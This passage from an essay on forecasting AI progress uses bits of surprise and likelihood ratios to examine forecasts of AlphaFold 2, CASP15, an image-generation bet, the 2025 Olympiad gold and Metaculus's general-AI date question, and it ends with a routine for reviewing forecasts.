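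AlphaFold 1's lead in 2018 deserves a ratio of perhaps 2. A team about to reach 90 would very likely have done well in the previous contest, but a team that was about to reach 75 might well have done so too. The end-to-end prototypes might get 1.5, since they made a different kind of system conceivable while losing badly. Slow progress in refining the details of predicted structures counts against, at 0.7. Then

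1/14 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.15

which is a 13% chance, and 2.9 bits of surprise when the median came in at 92.4. DeepMind's full-time team and its coronavirus predictions add very little, because someone who had seen the 2018 result already expected DeepMind to keep working on proteins.

| Base rate | Signs cancel out (1) | Combined ratio of 2.1 | Combined ratio of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 3% | 6% | 13% |
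| 6.7% | 6.7% | 13% | 26% |
| 15% | 15% | 27% | 47% |

Even the most generous combination of assumptions gives a probability below 50%. Moving from odds of 1 to 14 to even odds takes a combined likelihood ratio of 14, or almost four independent signs that each double the odds. The public record in mid-2020 didn't contain those signs.

A single good measurement could have been enough to raise the AlphaFold 2 forecast sharply. CAMEO, a companion to CASP, continuously scores predictions against the structures that laboratories release each week. If DeepMind had entered an early AlphaFold 2 there and averaged 85, a likelihood ratio of 30 would have been reasonable, and the forecast would have risen from 13% to 82%. For images, the GLIDE paper provided roughly this kind of evidence, which explains more of the gap between the 71% forecast for DALL-E 2 and the 13% forecast for AlphaFold 2 than any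 difference in the forecaster's diligence. The 13% forecast was still reasonable, because a method that gave AlphaFold 2 an 80% chance on the evidence of mid-2020 would have produced many false alarms elsewhere.

### Correcting too far

After a surprise, forecasters naturally raise their estimates for similar events. Two Metaculus questions, written after AlphaFold 2 and DALL-E 2, suggest how that can go wrong.

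The Metaculus question on whether an Alphabet company would win CASP15, the 2022 contest, closed on 31 October that year. Metaculus shows a community forecast of 90% from 127 forecasters. The forecast is undated, so it is presumably the final value. The community seems to have been less sure for part of the time. Metaculus' baseline score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 − surprise in bits), averaged over the period when people could forecast. The answer was No, so a steady 90% would have scored −232, but the community scored −140.7. If that average covers nearly the whole period, the average surprise was 2.4 bits, which corresponds to a forecast of about 81%.

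DeepMind didn't enter the 2022 round, as Kryshtafovych and colleagues state in the organisers' overview. The organisers released the last proteins on 29 July and usually gave teams three weeks, so it was too late for DeepMind to enter for about the last two months before the question closed. It is unclear whether forecasters could have known that at the time.

They were mostly right about the technology. All the most successful methods in 2022 built on AlphaFold 2, and the best alternative, David Baker's RosettaFold, followed similar principles. Where the 90% went wrong is easier to see after splitting it:

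P(Alphabet wins) = P(it enters) × P(it wins, if it enters)

A 90% forecast needs both factors to be about 95%. The essayist on Metaculus who gave 40% put the first at 50%, which implies 80% for the second. He reasoned that DeepMind had already got its publicity and that top scores were now too high for another leap, so the company might prefer a more applied demonstration. He also expected rivals to use AlphaFold's published code, and they did use it and improve on it. For about a third of the proteins, the best methods gained at least 10% in GDT_TS over a standard AlphaFold 2 run, chiefly by generating many more candidate structures. DeepMind later ran the 2022 proteins outside the contest, at the organisers' request, and got results very similar to the best entries. An official DeepMind entry would therefore have been a strong contender, but 95% looks too high for the second factor as well.

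The other question concerned Scott Alexander's bet on five difficult picture prompts. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) opened on 22 December 2022 and asked whether a model would win during 2023, as judged by Edwin Chen, whose raters had rejected Alexander's first claim of victory. The page shows a community prediction of 90% from 85 forecasters, again without a date. In January 2024, Chen accepted that two of the prompts had been met, one short of the three required.

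Other forecasters were less confident. *2023 prediction evaluations* reports its author's bet on No on Manifold in February 2023, at a price of about 71%, and a price of 62% at the end of the year, while everyone waited for Chen. Astral Codex Ten also gives 62% for prediction markets. The surprise was therefore 3.3 bits at Metaculus' figure, 1.8 at the February price and 1.4 at the year-end price.

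The trader said little about image generators when he placed the bet. He had read Chen's earlier verdict and concluded that it would be hard to please Chen, who seemed to want pictures from which a stranger could reconstruct the prompt. His lesson was "Always know your judge". When DALL-E 3 came out, the trader generated two pictures per prompt. One prompt clearly succeeded, one was debatable, one might have succeeded with more attempts, and two looked hopeless. Both Metaculus questions therefore depended on a trend, which forecasters had judged well, and on a decision by particular people. Image generators also needed more time to improve, and the bet was won with GPT-4o in June 2025.

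How far should one surprise move a forecast? Suppose someone thinks a field is probably slow, with a 10% chance of a breakthrough at each contest, but allows a 20% chance that it is fast, with a 60% chance each time. His forecast for the next contest is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%

Then the breakthrough comes. It was six times as probable in a fast field, so the odds that the field is fast go from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a 60% chance. The forecast for the contest after that becomes

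0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 60% = 40%

One surprise has doubled his forecast, as it should, but it couldn't have raised it to 90%, because even certainty that the field was fast would only have given him 60%. To reach 90%, he would have to add a third kind of field, faster than the other two, and he should then ask why he hadn't thought of it before.

The two misses were chosen for this discussion because they were misses, so they don't show that Metaculus overcorrects in general. A calibrated forecaster who makes fifty independent forecasts at 90% has a 97% chance of at least two misses. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), Metaculus' forecasts would have placed it in the 99.5th percentile of a contest on 2023's events, across fifty questions on many subjects. On AI specifically, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of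 64 resolved questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting progress too soon. That analysis predates DALL-E 2, so it can't show how the surprise affected anyone's forecasts.

Some forecasters have corrected for past errors by about the right amount. After the 2022 benchmark contest, in which forecasters badly underestimated scores on MATH, its organiser registered his own forecasts for the following June. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reports that his forecasts were slightly too high on MATH and too low on MMLU. Two results are weak evidence, but a good correction should produce errors in both directions.

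### Improbable or informative

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. Several people had made dated forecasts of whether an AI would win gold by the end of that year.

| Forecaster | Made in | Chance given | Surprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament | 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
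| Paul Christiano | 2021 | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Experts in the same tournament | 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2021 | At least 16% | At most 2.6 bits |

By this measure, it was among the most surprising AI results of the decade for the superforecasters, who also had several months more evidence than Christiano and Yudkowsky. How much any of them should have changed their minds in July 2025 depends on the likelihood ratio between two explanations of the result, not on how improbable it was under one forecast. An improbable event, such as a particular lottery draw, can be nearly useless for telling explanations apart.

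Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medal was a case of this kind. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, the US team's coach (not the Edwin Chen who judged the image bet), which run from 5 for the easiest problems to 50 for the hardest.

| Problem | Difficulty | Solved by the two models? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 | Yes |
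| 4 | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | 50 | No |

An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had one. The other five were rated 25 or lower for difficulty, and only one other Olympiad since 2000 had that many problems in that range. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Even the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before the Olympiad, solved the problem rated 25 when given several attempts. The sixth problem was far beyond anything an AI had done. The contest therefore had almost no problems that were slightly too hard for earlier AI, so a moderate improvement in the new models would not have shown in their scores.

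Before the contest, Epoch AI (2025) warned that the score needed for gold depends on how hard human contestants find the problems, so a medal might provide no evidence of new abilities. It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google published a result, and expected it to get there mostly through tedious case-by-case proofs. It wanted to see creativity, and gave a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are normally the hardest.

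Both models then solved problem 3. Taken literally, the 5% event happened, and Epoch AI's surprise was 4.3 bits. But problem 3 was unusually easy for its position, and Epoch AI found that the obvious approach solves it. The problem's number had been a stand-in for its difficulty, and in 2025 it was a poor one. Despite the surprise, Epoch AI therefore had good reason to barely change its view of what AI can do.

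The opposing case rests on which systems won. AlphaProof, the record-holder from 2024, was a specialised program that wrote formal proofs. The 2025 models wrote proofs in ordinary prose, which language models had struggled to do because the training that made them good at mathematics relied mostly on problems with short answers. In spring 2025 the best language models available could solve two of the six problems in the US national contest. Epoch AI had forecast a 60% chance that some language model would solve three Olympiad problems, enough for bronze or silver. The winning models solved five, which was clearly better than that forecast.

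Epoch AI accepts part of this. Each model had one submission and left no logical gaps in five proofs, which Epoch AI regards as a real gain in reliability. It says the gain could matter wherever people can recognize a good answer but no program can check one. It doesn't think the models needed new mathematical abilities. A formal system from the company Harmonic gives that view some support, since it solved the same five problems and also failed on the sixth.

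The two views are compatible once each has its own hypothesis. With illustrative numbers:

| Hypothesis | Chance of the 2025 result if true | If false | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI has become creative at mathematics | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Language models can learn to write long proofs reliably | 50% | 5% | 10 |

Someone who gave both hypotheses a 20% chance beforehand should now give the first 31% and the second 71%. The size of the update from the gold medal therefore depends on the hypothesis. The medal was valuable evidence for forecasting which companies could next automate proof-checking, legal drafting or other tasks that can't be marked automatically, but weak evidence for forecasting solutions to problems that need a new idea. Later results on research mathematics were much more useful for forecasting those solutions.

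As with AlphaFold 2, the measured surprise depends on the baseline date. Nearly all of the superforecasters' 5.4 bits of surprise came from progress between 2022 and mid-2025 that they could have followed month by month. Anyone who had kept their forecast up to date would have been little surprised in July.

### A date that moved later while scores rose

Metaculus has a long-running question about when developers will first announce a "weakly general" AI system. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the community's median date moved later, even though benchmark scores rose quickly during that time. Forecasters on the site don't have to explain their predictions, so the reasons are uncertain, but the question's terms suggest several possible ones that have little to do with pessimism about AI.

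A single system must meet four conditions. It must pass a Turing test of the type that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019. It must score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd sentences. It must score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, reading the questions from pictures of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers. And it must learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

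Progress on hard mathematics or coding tests does little to satisfy the conditions on that list. The SAT is far easier than the problems on which scores were rising, and the harder part of that condition is the limit on SAT papers in the training data. A developer that trains on most of the public internet can't easily show that its model saw fewer than ten, and this gets harder as datasets grow. Somebody also has to organise a Turing test, and a company has to spend effort on Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game, without any customer demand for it.

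Because the system must meet every condition, the overall probability depends mostly on the least likely one. Suppose that by some date three conditions each have a 95% chance and the fourth has 40%, all independent. The chance of meeting all four is 0.95³ × 0.4, or 34%. If better models raise the first three to 99%, the total rises only to 39%. If another year without a serious attempt then lowers the fourth from 40% to 30%, the total falls to 29%. A forecaster could then reasonably move the predicted date later even though scores had risen.

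A forecast date also gets later simply because time passes without success, as happened with StarCraft. A forecaster who saw the same monthly chance of success throughout would have moved her median eleven months later between August 2025 and July 2026. If a forecast slipped by less than that, the expected wait got shorter even though the date got later. It's worth subtracting the elapsed time before reading a later date as bad news for AI.

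A forecaster interested in capability would do better to ask a separate question about each condition. If the predicted dates for the SAT and the Winograd sentences stay the same while the date for Montezuma's Revenge changes, she has learned about developers' priorities and doesn't need to revise her view of the technology.

### A review routine

Reviews work best on fixed dates, such as every six months. A review held the week after a striking miss will be about that miss, and the forecaster is then most likely to overcorrect.

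1. **Score everything that has resolved.** For each forecast, write down the surprise in bits beside the amount expected. A forecast of 90% has an expected surprise of 0.47 bits, so ten of them should total about 4.7. Two misses in ten bring the total to 7.9 bits, which looks bad but happens to a calibrated forecaster about a quarter of the time. If the total is within that sort of range, leave the method alone.
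2. **Sort the misses by kind.** Timing, size and kind cover most cases, but the CASP15 question fits none of them. It needs a fourth pile for decisions by companies, judges and organisers.
3. **Change one assumption, and rerun the old forecasts with it.** Keep the change only if the average surprise over all of them goes down, including the ones that were right.

Sorting the misses often points to the assumption.

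| Miss | Pile | Assumption to examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores on MATH in 2022 | Size | Recent progress on the test is a good guide to next year's |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Timing | A forecast made in 2022 can stand for three years |
| The image bet in 2023 | Timing, and a decision | The judge will accept a near miss |
| An Alphabet win at CASP15 | A decision | The company will enter |
| DALL-E 2 | Kind | The list of questions covers the important fields |

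The third step requires the most discipline, because almost any change will improve the forecast that prompted it. A forecaster who gave 90% to an Alphabet win at CASP15 might decide to halve every forecast that depends on a company's plans. At 45%, her surprise at the CASP15 result would fall from 3.3 bits to 0.9, a reduction of about 2.5 bits. But each time a company does what she expected, halving her 90% forecast adds exactly one bit of surprise. Three such successes for every failure are enough to make the new rule worse than the old one, and calibrated 90% forecasts come true nine times for every failure.

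A narrower change passes the same check more easily. She could estimate the chance of entry separately and lower it only when the company has little left to gain, as DeepMind did after 2020. Most of her old forecasts would then stay the same. A new base rate and a new way of combining signs should wait for the next review, because if she made all three changes at once, she couldn't tell which had helped.
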